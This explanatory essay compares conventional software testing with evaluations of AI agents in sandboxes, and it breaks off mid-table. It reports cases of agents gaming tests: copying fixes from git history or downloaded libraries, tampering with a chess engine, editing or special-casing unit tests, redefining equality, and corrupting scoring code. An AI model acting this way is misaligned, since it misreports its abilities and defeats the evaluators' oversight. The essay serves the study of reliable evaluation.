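# Testing an AI agent that can inspect its own test: how it differs from conventional software testing

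## Test harnesses, AI agents and what an agent can see during a test

Software testing means running a program under controlled conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Developers have automated most of it, so one piece of code runs another and records a pass or a fail. Companies and government institutes now test AI models in a similar way. These tests are usually called evaluations, and many of them test agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and receives the result before choosing the next one.

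Tests of AI agents and tests of conventional software share vocabulary and often code, but an agent can find out more about its test while the test runs. A sorting function receives only a list, whereas an agent receives a task and a computer that often holds parts of the test.

### Testing a sorting function

Suppose a programmer has written a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. A unit test, which tests one small piece of a program, calls the function with the list 3, 1, 2 and passes if the function returns 1, 2, 3. The function is the *system under test*. The *test harness* is the code that prepares the input, calls the function, collects the result and records the verdict. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Here it is the list 1, 2, 3, which the programmer worked out beforehand and typed into the test. The documentation of *unittest*,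 a standard Python testing tool, has a similar example that shuffles the numbers from 0 to 9, sorts them and checks that the result matches the original sequence.

A tester can also use an oracle that doesn't rely on a stored answer, such as a second, independently written sorting program whose results are compared with the first, or a check that the numbers are in ascending order and none is missing. The choice of oracle doesn't affect the function, because it receives only the list. The expected answer may be in a file in the next folder, but the function contains no instruction to open that file. A programmer could write a function that opened it, but the programmer would then be responsible for the cheating, and the instruction would be visible in the code.

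### Testing an agent

An agent test has more parts than a conventional software test. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file on its own. The software around it, the *scaffold*, gives it instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which may take hundreds of calls. The model gets all its information about its surroundings from this growing prompt, and its earlier tool calls largely determine what the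 prompt contains.

The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, a restricted computer environment, typically a container or virtual machine, that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The agent receives its task as a written instruction, and a *grader*, the oracle of an AI evaluation, scores what it produces. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes three kinds of grader: code, another model working from written criteria, and human reviewers. It also separates what an agent reports from what it has done. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

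"Harness" has two senses in this literature. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs and scores the tasks, and "agent harness" for the scaffold. The scaffold is part of the system under test, because a score always measures a model and a scaffold working together.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks), consists of real bugs from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each bug is graded with two sets of unit tests. One set fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is properly fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and guards against damage to the rest of the program. The agent's change must pass both sets. The agent evaluation therefore contains a conventional software test, and the result of that test becomes the agent's score. The model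 does not see these tests. It sees the code before the fix and the description of the problem, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as the view of a project's maintainer.

A run produces a *transcript*, the record of the agent's actions, their results and, where available, its reasoning. Transcripts are long, whereas the sorting test produces just an input, an output and a verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, collected 6,390 transcripts by giving nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, each agent worked in a sandboxed Linux machine with five tools: a Python interpreter, a command line, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting answers. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, filled the model's working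 memory or used up 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages.

The reasoning in a transcript is the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a task. It is useful but incomplete evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the chain of thought often did not mention the actions the institute was looking for, and that one model frequently wrote no reasoning before taking them.

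### What is within reach

*How Claude Code works*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, explains that when a user starts the agent in a folder, it can access the files there, the recent history of the code and stored instructions, and can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal. An agent may also receive some information without searching for it. Bolin writes that before Codex sees the user's request, its scaffold gives the model information about which folder it is in, which folders it may write to and what network access it has.

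During an evaluation, an agent that routinely explores its environment may also encounter the software that runs the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical benchmark. Its environment contains the programs the agent should analyse, as well as the software that runs the containers, configuration files, the code that coordinates the runs, and the scoring mechanism. How much of this an agent can see depends on how carefully the developers built the sandbox.

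| What an agent can find | Its use in the work | What the test may have left there |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code, documentation, existing tests | Scoring code, model solutions, output of earlier runs |
| Version history | The reasons for the code's present form | The later change that repaired the bug |
| Configuration | How to build and start the program | The answer, or the grader's settings |
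| Running processes | Whether a server is up or has crashed | Programs that record or score the run |
| Package services | Libraries that the code depends on | A newer release of the same code, already repaired |
| Network addresses | The server or database that the task concerns | The evaluator's other systems, public pages with solutions |
| Wording | The requirements and limits of the task | Phrases and answer formats typical of tests |

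Few of the items in the table could be removed from the test. An agent needs the source files to repair anything, and it often needs libraries to run the program it is supposed to fix. But leftovers reach the agent through the same channel as this useful material.

Version history is the clearest case. Programmers keep code in a repository, usually managed with Git, which stores earlier states of a project and a note on each change. To make a test task, a benchmark's designers take a real project and restore its files to their state just before the developers fixed a certain bug. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from Poolside, a company that trains coding models, points out that this leaves the stored history unchanged. Unless someone cleans it, the history continues up to the day the designers copied the project, so it contains the fix. At Anthropic, Claude gained an unfair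 advantage on some internal tasks by examining a different leftover, the Git history from previous trials.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published similar cases from its own logs. CAISI had allowed agents on SWE-bench Verified to use the internet so that they could install the libraries each task required. OpenAI's o3 model used that access to download the newest version of the library it was meant to repair and read how someone else had solved the problem. On another benchmark, the evaluators found that the answer to a task had been left by accident in a configuration file the agents could access.

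Subtler clues can show an agent that a solution exists without revealing the solution. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a task built from a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but the machine's software was newer than the fix. Cursor says models sometimes infer from such details that they are being evaluated, especially when the task comes from an old public project.

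### Repairing the sorting function

If the sorting function has a bug that drops repeated numbers, it returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 3, 2. A conventional test calls the function with that list, gets three numbers instead of four, and records a fail. Running the test again only repeats these steps.

An evaluator then gives an agent the repository and asks it to repair the function, planning to score the result with unit tests. In Anthropic's manual, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, searches for and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. Here the agent might find that the function converts the list into a set, a data structure that cannot hold duplicates, and replace that step, as the evaluator intended.

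Suppose the scoring tests are in the repository and the agent reads them, as a careful programmer would, to learn exactly what behaviour they require. It then also knows that the test uses the list 3, 1, 3, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3, 3. The agent could add one line of code that returns that answer for that input, and the function would pass while still losing duplicates from every other list. Hamin and Edelman, in their overview of CAISI's findings, call this *grader gaming*, which means exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

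The agent may also search the version history to learn when the bug was introduced, which is a sensible step too. If the history includes the fix, the search may return the corrected function, which the agent could then copy. The agent could also find the fix on the project's public page. Hamin and Edelman call passing this way *solution contamination*, because the agent has found information that improperly reveals the answer. A programmer would use the same commands to understand the code, so a reviewer may have to read the results as well as the commands to tell whether contamination occurred.

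Evaluators can close some of these routes. SWE-bench Verified withholds the scoring tests from agents, and its scoring system restores the test files before grading. CAISI observed that agents that edited those files therefore gained nothing. Neither measure stops an agent from looking for answers in the repository's history or on the internet.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Much of the evidence about agents that solve tests in unintended ways comes from security exercises called capture-the-flag tasks. The "flag" is a secret string of characters hidden in a deliberately vulnerable practice system. The player finds a weakness, uses it to get in, and submits the string as proof. In a simple case, the player receives the address of a practice web server, discovers that it mishandles a certain kind of request, and uses the fault to read a protected file. Cybench, a benchmark that CAISI uses, takes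 its 40 tasks from past competitions for human hackers.

The format suits automated testing because the grader only has to compare two strings, and a good flag is very hard to guess. CAISI analysed guessing by 14 models on Cybench and found that all of them tried it on at least one task and none succeeded. But a correct flag is evidence only that the agent has the string. Competitors often publish accounts of how they solved a puzzle, and an agent with internet access may find the flag in one of them. Some security benchmarks check for an effect instead, such as a target server that has stopped responding, but an agent can cause that by overloading the server without using the flaw that the task is about.

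The boundary of the exercise is also unusually important in these tasks, because the agent is supposed to break into the practice system but not the machine that runs the exercise. Each of AISI's tasks therefore has a defined scope and a set of rules. Both kinds of break-in take the same skill, which is why Abdelnabi and colleagues regard cheating and competence in this field as uses of the same capability.

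### When looking around is part of the job

An agent is *probing* when it explores more of its surroundings than the task needs, such as the network, the scoring code or neighbouring systems. This definition can be hard to apply, because an agent often cannot know what a task needs until it has looked. Developers also encourage agents to explore. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent, for example, recommends exploring before planning and planning before writing code. It also advises users to give the agent a check it can run, so that it can keep working until the check passes. An agent that looks for the tests and works until they pass is therefore following the approach the guide recommends.

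Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the exact steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. In one flight-booking task, the company's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

The two government institutes define misconduct differently. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose for the measurement, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or could have known better. AISI considers whether the action was outside the task's scope or against its rules, and adds that the label need not imply an intent to deceive. CAISI's test is more useful for interpreting a score, because a copied repair spoils the result even if nobody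 forbade copying. But it would be a harsh way to judge conduct, since an agent with internet access and no instruction against looking things up disobeys nobody by doing so.

The same discovery can be harmless in one test and ruin another. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far agents can get in attacking known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the source code, the version history up to and including the repair, the text of the repair, and the exact command the grader will use to start the program. It can alter and rebuild its own copy, but the scoring uses separate copies that it cannot affect. An agent that reads the repair in SWE-bench Verified has found the answer, whereas ExploitBench provides the repair deliberately because it measures what an agent can do once the flaw is public.

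## The assumptions of conventional testing and how a probing agent breaks them

Whether a discovery spoils a test depends on what the tester wants to conclude from a pass. A tester tries a few inputs and then trusts the program with many untried ones. Computer scientists have studied the conditions that justify this step since the 1970s, with conventional programs in mind. A sorting function meets some of these conditions almost automatically, but an agent in a sandbox can break them in the course of its work.

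### What a passed test supports

If the sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, it does not follow that it will sort 9, 4, 7 correctly. The tester assumes that it will, because the two lists are alike in every way that should matter. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, called such assumptions hypotheses and argued that testers should state them openly. They put the reasoning in one line:

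H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness(P, SP)

P is the program, SP is its specification (a precise description of what it should do), T is the set of tests, and H is the set of hypotheses about the program. If the hypotheses hold and the program passes every test, the program is correct. So if a faulty program passes every test, at least one hypothesis is false.

A *uniformity hypothesis* is the assumption that the program behaves the same way for a whole group of inputs, so one input can represent the rest. For example, a tester might use 5, 3 to represent all two-number lists in descending order. A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that if the program is correct for all inputs up to a certain size, it is also correct for larger ones. For example, a tester might try lists of up to three numbers and then trust the function with a list of a thousand. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests, ranging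 from an exhaustive and usually infinite set if the tester assumes almost nothing to none if the tester assumes the program is correct.

Such hypotheses can work well for ordinary code. Gaudel's 1995 survey, *Testing can be formal, too*, describes a trial on a small filtering procedure from a nuclear shutdown system. An earlier project had produced 1,345 deliberately damaged versions of the procedure. The researchers generated five sets of 282 tests from the same hypotheses, choosing different representatives for each set, and each set caught between 96.5% and 97.8% of the damaged versions. The choice of representatives made little difference, as one would expect if the uniformity hypothesis held, though the trial covered only one small program.

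A hypothesis can fail because a program stores information that the tester isn't checking. Bernot and colleagues give an example using a stack, a pile of items from which a program can remove only the one it added last. One stack receives the number 1. Another receives 1 and then 2, after which the program removes the 2. The two stacks should now be identical, and a tester who compares their heights and contents finds no difference. But the program also counts how many items it has added to each stack since the last removal. When that count is one, reading the top item returns the height of the stack instead. If the tester adds a 0 to both stacks and reads the top, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2. A programmer reading the code would notice the odd instruction to return the height.

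This dependence on past events is a bug in the stack, but an agent has it by design, because everything in its growing prompt can influence its next action.

### Deciding whether a program has passed

A further difficulty is that "Success" in the formula depends on the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true or false. The survey compares this with an imaginary oracle, the "ground truth", that is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no real oracle can be both sound and complete.

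Some programs have no usable oracle. In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker called them non-testable, and included programs whose correct output a person could work out in principle, but only with unreasonable effort. Gaudel gives the example of compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor. No general procedure can decide whether the translation is equivalent to the original.

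More often an oracle exists but misses some faults. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, write that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because they often check only part of a program's output or internal state. This does limited harm when faults arise by accident, because a programmer who makes a mistake in a sorting function is unlikely to make exactly the one the oracle overlooks. The harm grows when a process produces many candidate programs and keeps those that pass.

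GenProg, a tool for repairing faulty programs, is such a process. It makes random changes to a program's code and favours the versions that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A check for missing numbers would have rejected it.

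NIST requires scoring functions in AI evaluations to capture what the evaluator intended and to resist gaming by the model. The test oracle for an ordinary sorting function only has to meet the first requirement.

### Four assumptions

To conclude from passed tests that a program will behave well in use, a tester needs four assumptions: the tester chooses the inputs, the program cannot read or alter the oracle, it behaves the same in the test as in use, and repeated runs are comparable. Testers of conventional software seldom have to think about all four.

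For Barr and colleagues, a stimulus is anything that can change the program's observable behaviour, including its configuration, the contents of a database and the state of attached devices. A careful tester sets all these inputs before running the test. If the program received different ones, the tester would have no reason to treat the test as representative of its group.

Definitions in conventional testing take for granted that the program and the oracle are separate. In the framework of Staats and colleagues, a tester selects an oracle from a set of possible ones, and the oracle judges the program on a given test. The program has no part in the selection. Gaudel points out that the separation can be incomplete, because checking a complicated result may require a function that decides whether two values are equal, and that function is often part of the program under test. If the function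 is faulty, the oracle is faulty too. But such a fault is accidental, and the tester can check the function separately.

The assumption that a program will behave the same in use as in testing rests partly on the uniformity hypothesis, since the tester groups the test's inputs with those that users will supply later. It also rests on what Gaudel calls the minimal hypothesis, that the program's operations behave like mathematical functions, unaffected by any internal state. She says this is far from a weak assumption. Programmers could ensure it holds by banning shared variables and side effects, but she considers this too strict to be realistic. She proposes a looser condition, that the program only has to look like a function from outside.

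Barr and colleagues make runs comparable by using a "reliable reset", a special stimulus that returns a component to its starting state. After a reset, an ordinary program should give the same output for the same input, so a tester who sees a different output knows that the code or its environment has changed. Some programs still behave differently from run to run. For these, Gaudel mentions a fairness hypothesis, which usually means that the program will show all its possible behaviours if the tester repeats the test often enough.

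### The two kinds of test in symbols

In a conventional test, the oracle R compares the input x with the program's output P(x) and gives the verdict:

R(x, P(x))

P receives only x and has no access to R.

An agent test starts with the sandbox in some state e₀ and a prompt o₀. At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment changes and returns a new observation:

aₜ ∼ π(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

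(eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = F(eₜ, aₜ)

The *policy* π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, here the model working within its scaffold. It depends on everything the agent has observed and done so far. The sign ∼ means that the choice is partly random, so the same history can lead to different actions. F stands for the environment, which might run a command and return its output. After n steps, the grader G scores the final state:

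G(eₙ)

The tester fixes the initial environment e₀ and the first observation o₀. Every later observation depends partly on the agent's own actions, and e₀ may include the answer key or parts of the grader. If the agent opens the file containing the key, the key becomes part of the next observation and can affect every action after it. If the agent can write to the grader's files, the verdict comes from whatever code those files contain at the end of the run, rather than from the original grader G. Even if the agent cannot access the grader, the grader checks only part of the final environment eₙ, so the agent can sometimes change that part without doing the task.

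Barr and colleagues' definitions still apply here. In their diagram of a test, anything outside the stimuli and observations neither affects the program nor is affected by it. A forgotten configuration file becomes a stimulus when the agent reads it, though the evaluator may think it is outside the test. The evaluator has then unknowingly run a different test from the one planned.

Programs that influence their own later inputs are older than language models. When engineers test a braking controller in a simulator, for example, each command changes the speed that the controller reads next. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve software that would stop aircraft smoothly on a carrier. Suspiciously good solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and sometimes rolled over to zero.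 The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the controller got a perfect score. A braking controller can only set pressures, but an agent that can write and run code can act on its surroundings in far more ways. NIST identifies this as the reason the problem is particularly acute in agent evaluations.

The table shows where each assumption can fail, using the repair of the sorting function as the example.

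| Assumption | Where an agent run can break it | In the sorting repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tester chooses the inputs | Every observation after the prompt | The agent opens an old version of the code |
| The program cannot read the oracle | An observation that contains the answer or the scoring code | The agent learns that the test expects 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| The program cannot alter the oracle | An action that changes the grader or its data | The agent edits the expected list |
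| It behaves the same in test and in use | The policy's choice, if something in the prompt indicates a test | The agent adds a special case because a test will check only one list |
| Repeated runs are comparable | The starting state, and the random element in the policy | One run repairs the function, and the next copies the fix from the history |

The tester loses control of the inputs in every agent run, because finding information is part of the ability being tested. The other assumptions fail only in some runs, and evaluators can make several of these failures less likely. SWE-bench Verified, for example, protects its scoring tests by withholding them and restoring the test files. Using a clean copy of the sandbox for each attempt gives all runs the same starting point, but they may still take different routes, which makes an average score harder to interpret. It is harder to ensure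 that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in use, because that depends on the model as much as on the sandbox.

One failure can also lead to another. An agent that looks up the old code has chosen an input the tester did not intend, and that input may reveal the answer. If it does, passing the test is no longer evidence that the agent could repair a similar function whose history contains no fix. In Bernot and colleagues' terms, the tester's uniformity hypothesis has failed, because the agent relied on a feature of the test task that is missing from the tasks it was meant to represent.

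### Programs built to recognise a test

Conventional programs can also behave differently under test. The best-known example is the engine control software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. This software, which American law calls a "defeat device", turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted harmful nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

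Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test without access to the laboratory's instruments. The EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals it used, which closely matched the federal test procedure. Contag, Li and colleagues argue in *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of the software, that the testing method made the cheating possible, because regulators used a standardised procedure and measured only tailpipe emissions. The regulators chose the inputs, had sole control of the measurement and could repeat the test as often as they liked. Their only false assumption was that the cars behaved the same on the road, but it made the results almost worthless as a guide to pollution.

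Computer hardware makers have an incentive to do something similar with speed tests. SPEC, which publishes standard processor benchmarks, found that a compiler had used advance knowledge of one benchmark program's code and data to apply a transformation of little use elsewhere. SPEC attached this finding to results such as its *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023) and stopped publishing results that rely on the transformation. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* identifies the compiler as Intel's and puts the number of affected results at over 2,600. The program did run faster on these machines, but the speed gain did not carry over to the other programs that the benchmark was supposed to represent.

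*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) cites a cruder example from phones, in which software detected a certain benchmark and ran the processor faster during it than at other times. Some malicious software looks for signs that an analyst is watching and does nothing suspicious while it finds any.

In all these cases, an engineer or a malware author knew roughly what the test would look like and wrote the program's response in advance. With enough effort, someone could find that response in the code.

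### A formal definition of software doping

The Volkswagen affair led some computer scientists to seek a precise way to distinguish such programs from legitimate ones. In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) first describe software informally as doped if its manufacturer has included a hidden function that intentionally favours some party against the interest of the user or of society. Intention is hard to establish, however. An update that disabled iPhones with unauthorised repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a fault. The formal definitions therefore leave intention out and compare runs of the program.

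Take a printer. The program S has a parameter p, such as the brand of the ink cartridge, and receives an input i, such as a document. S(p)(i) is the set of outputs it may produce. The program is *clean* if, for every two parameters of interest p and p′ and every standard input i,

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

A printer that refuses a competitor's compatible cartridge is doped by this definition, since the same document gives different results depending on the cartridge. But the definition covers only standard inputs. If those are the conditions of the official emissions test, a car with low emissions under those conditions counts as clean.

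D'Argenio and colleagues close this gap by also considering inputs close to the standard ones. They introduce a distance d between inputs and another between outputs, with tolerances κᵢ and κₒ. For a program that gives one output per input, the condition is as follows. A program is *robustly clean* if, for all parameters of interest p and p′, every standard input i and every other input i′,

d(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ implies d(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ κₒ

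Inputs close to the standard inputs must give outputs close to the standard outputs. If a program has several possible outputs, each output of one run must be close to a possible output of the other. A more general version, *f-clean*, replaces the fixed tolerances with a function f that sets how far the outputs may differ for each distance between the inputs.

A toy engine shows how the stricter definition works. Its pollution equals the cube of the throttle setting divided by twice the dose of a cleaning fluid. The throttle goes up to 2, but the official test covers only settings up to 1. The honest program sets the dose to the square of the throttle setting, so pollution is half the throttle setting. The doped program does the same up to 1, but above that it sets the dose to the throttle setting itself, so pollution is half the square of the throttle setting. Both programs give readings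 of at most 0.5 in the official test, but at full throttle the honest engine's pollution is 1 and the doped engine's is 2. With an output tolerance of 1 and an input tolerance wide enough to cover the engine's whole range, the honest program passes. The doped program fails because its full-throttle reading is at least 1.5 above any reading in the official test.

This approach suits agents in some ways, because it doesn't require proof of intent and it allows for random variation. It also makes clear that one run is not enough, since doping is a property of several runs taken together. A transcript of a single test can show that an agent behaved well in that test, but not that it would do so elsewhere.

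The obstacle is measuring the distance between inputs and between outputs. An evaluator can easily subtract one throttle setting from another, but has no comparable measure of how far a benchmark's repository is from a company's own code, or of how much two repairs differ in quality. The agent also gathers most of its input itself, so two runs that begin with identical prompts may soon contain different information. It is then unclear which inputs the evaluator should compare.

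### Programs that evolved to pass

Lehman and colleagues collected cases from research on artificial evolution in which programs defeated tests through behaviour that nobody wrote. Researchers in this field copy programs with random changes and keep those that score well or reproduce fastest. The collection contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", so it shows what can happen but not how often.

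The researcher Charles Ofria was studying simple self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a program mutated, he paused the system and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. He removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents. After a while, replication rates in the main population rose anyway.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they seemed harmless in the test and replicated quickly outside it. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator. When Ofria drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, the programs could no longer respond differently to the test. But some now only sometimes performed the task that sped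 up their replication. A program that performed it half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminating any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Another experiment broke the separation between program and oracle. It rewarded programs for producing output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and because of how the scoring function worked, the missing files gave it and all the others perfect scores.

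No engineer designed these behaviours, and the programs had no awareness of being tested. Random changes produced a variant that happened to pass, and selection preserved it. Closing the loophole often fixed the problem, though sometimes another loophole replaced it. For instance, Peter Krcah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump. Some scored well by being tall, so he changed the measure to how high a creature's lowest block rose above the ground. The next creatures included tall poles that toppled over and swung their lowest block into the air.

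Selection needs many generations to find such a route, and the result is still a fixed program that researchers can stop, rerun and examine. In the case of the deleted files, they looked at the high-scoring programs and saw that they didn't work.

### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

o3 was supposed to fix a library, but it downloaded the repaired version instead. It worked out the commands during the run, from the task and from what it found in its environment. It was not following instructions written for that benchmark, and its behaviour did not have to evolve over generations of attempts at that bug. In some later incidents, agents even formed theories about how their grader worked.

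Selection still plays a part because developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes the actions that led to them more likely. If a training task has a loophole, the model may learn to use it, which is called *reward hacking*. NIST notes that evaluators may be testing models that had a chance to learn such strategies in training. Training can therefore strengthen a general tendency to take shortcuts, and the running agent then works out a particular shortcut.

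This division affects what a tester can predict. Investigators who know the condition in a defeat device know when the software will switch, and researchers who have examined an evolved program can predict what it will do with the same inputs. But a transcript of an agent copying a fix from the version history shows one thing the model can do when a history is available, not what it will do when the history is missing but the network is open.

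### Is this ordinary security testing?

A security engineer may find little of this new. Virus analysts routinely run hostile programs, and organisers of programming contests run code from thousands of strangers. They assume that a program may interfere with its test, so they isolate it and keep the answers and the scoring out of its reach. On this view, an agent evaluation is just a test of an untrusted program, and evaluators ran into trouble because they trusted the agent.

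Much of the objection is right. Scoring on separate copies, as ExploitBench does, is the kind of precaution a contest organiser would take. Regulators learned a similar lesson from the Volkswagen affair. A week after its first notice to the company, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices as part of its oversight. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, says that testing cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, is no longer enough. Ofria's experience also applies, because making the test inputs resemble those in use helps against any program that reacts to the difference, whoever or whatever devised the reaction.

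Inspecting code works less well for language models than for conventional software. *How They Did It* describes a search through about 900 versions of engine software for known defeat devices, without running the engines. The researchers found a potential device in more than 400 versions, spanning eight years, because the same fixed instructions recurred from version to version. A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, which are also fixed but contain no readable line that checks for a test. Researchers can study a model's internal activity and read its commands after a run, but neither method shows everything the model might do in a new environment.

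A fix to the test is also less likely to last with an agent. A car cannot invent another way to recognise the laboratory after a regulator changes the procedure. Evolved populations sometimes found a new loophole, but only over further generations. An agent can try several approaches within one run. If the network is closed, it can search the files, and if the files hold no answer, it can examine the tests.

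General knowledge makes this search much shorter. Volkswagen's engineers had to know the federal test procedure, and Ofria's programs evolved their response by encountering the same inputs repeatedly. A language model has learned from large amounts of text about programming, including documentation for testing tools and discussions of public benchmarks, so it may recognise a test's layout the first time it sees the test and guess where the expected answers are.

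A virus analyst can cut a suspicious program off from almost everything and still learn what it does. An evaluator can't isolate an agent this way, because the task depends on the files, tools and libraries that would be removed. Unlike virus analysts, evaluators also need a fair measurement, often one that compares several models. NIST notes that a loophole in effect penalises the models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions.

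An exam for people is a closer precedent in some respects. Candidates know how exams work, can improvise, and need certain materials on the desk. Examiners have long dealt with this by controlling the materials, setting new questions and watching the candidates. They also rely on the candidates' fear of punishment, for which an evaluator has no obvious equivalent. Unlike an examiner, though, an evaluator can give an agent the same test a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can change one condition at a time to see which ones lead it to look for another way to pass.

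## Controlled experiments on what makes models exploit a test

Since 2025, several research groups have run agents on the same tasks many times while changing one condition, such as the instructions or the agent's access to files. They plant a loophole in the task or make it impossible, then count how often the agent uses a method they didn't intend.

In an early experiment from 2025, Palisade Research told models to beat a far stronger chess engine in an environment that the models could alter. Some of them tampered with the game rather than lose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) names OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among the models that did this, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that replaced the engine with a dummy program. A win in such a game is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering, since a weak player can in principle beat a strong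 one.

### Tasks that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that doubt by making it impossible to pass honestly. Its tasks are bug repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and programming puzzles from another, LiveCodeBench, with the tests changed to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. For the sorting function, such a test could expect 1, 2, 4 from the list 3, 1, 2. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test remains, but another test requires a different result for the same input. Agents were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent can pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

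A language model wrote the faulty tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any test that the original fix or an empty fix could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They had no standard solutions for the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and did not check those this way.

The researchers tested eight models. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from the setup rather than the kind of task, because the LiveCodeBench agents worked in a simpler scaffold without tools.

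Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others added a special case for the faulty test, or redefined "equal" so that any comparison succeeded. A few wrote code that used a hidden counter, like the one in Bernot and colleagues' faulty stack, to change its answer depending on how often the test had called it. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

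Passing a faulty test proves that the code is wrong, but not that the agent knew it. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified matching a faulty test by citing backward compatibility, an ordinary concern in software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Bug reports leave much unstated, so an agent may sometimes treat a faulty test as further information about what the maintainers want.

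### Access to the tests and the grader

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also scored lower on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it could not stop an agent from writing a special case for a test it had read.

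In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents edit code that trained a machine-learning model on one of three tasks, such as predicting credit risk. An agent could raise its score dishonestly by altering the scoring code or by letting the training code read the data reserved for the final test. To study these two exploits separately, the researchers set access rules that protected the scoring code, the test data, both or neither. They ran a scripted attacker 120 times under each rule with each of two language models, and they ran ordinary agents 240 times.

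| Access rule | Scripted attack on the scoring code | Scripted use of the test data | Ordinary agents that corrupted the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Succeeds | Succeeds | 50% |
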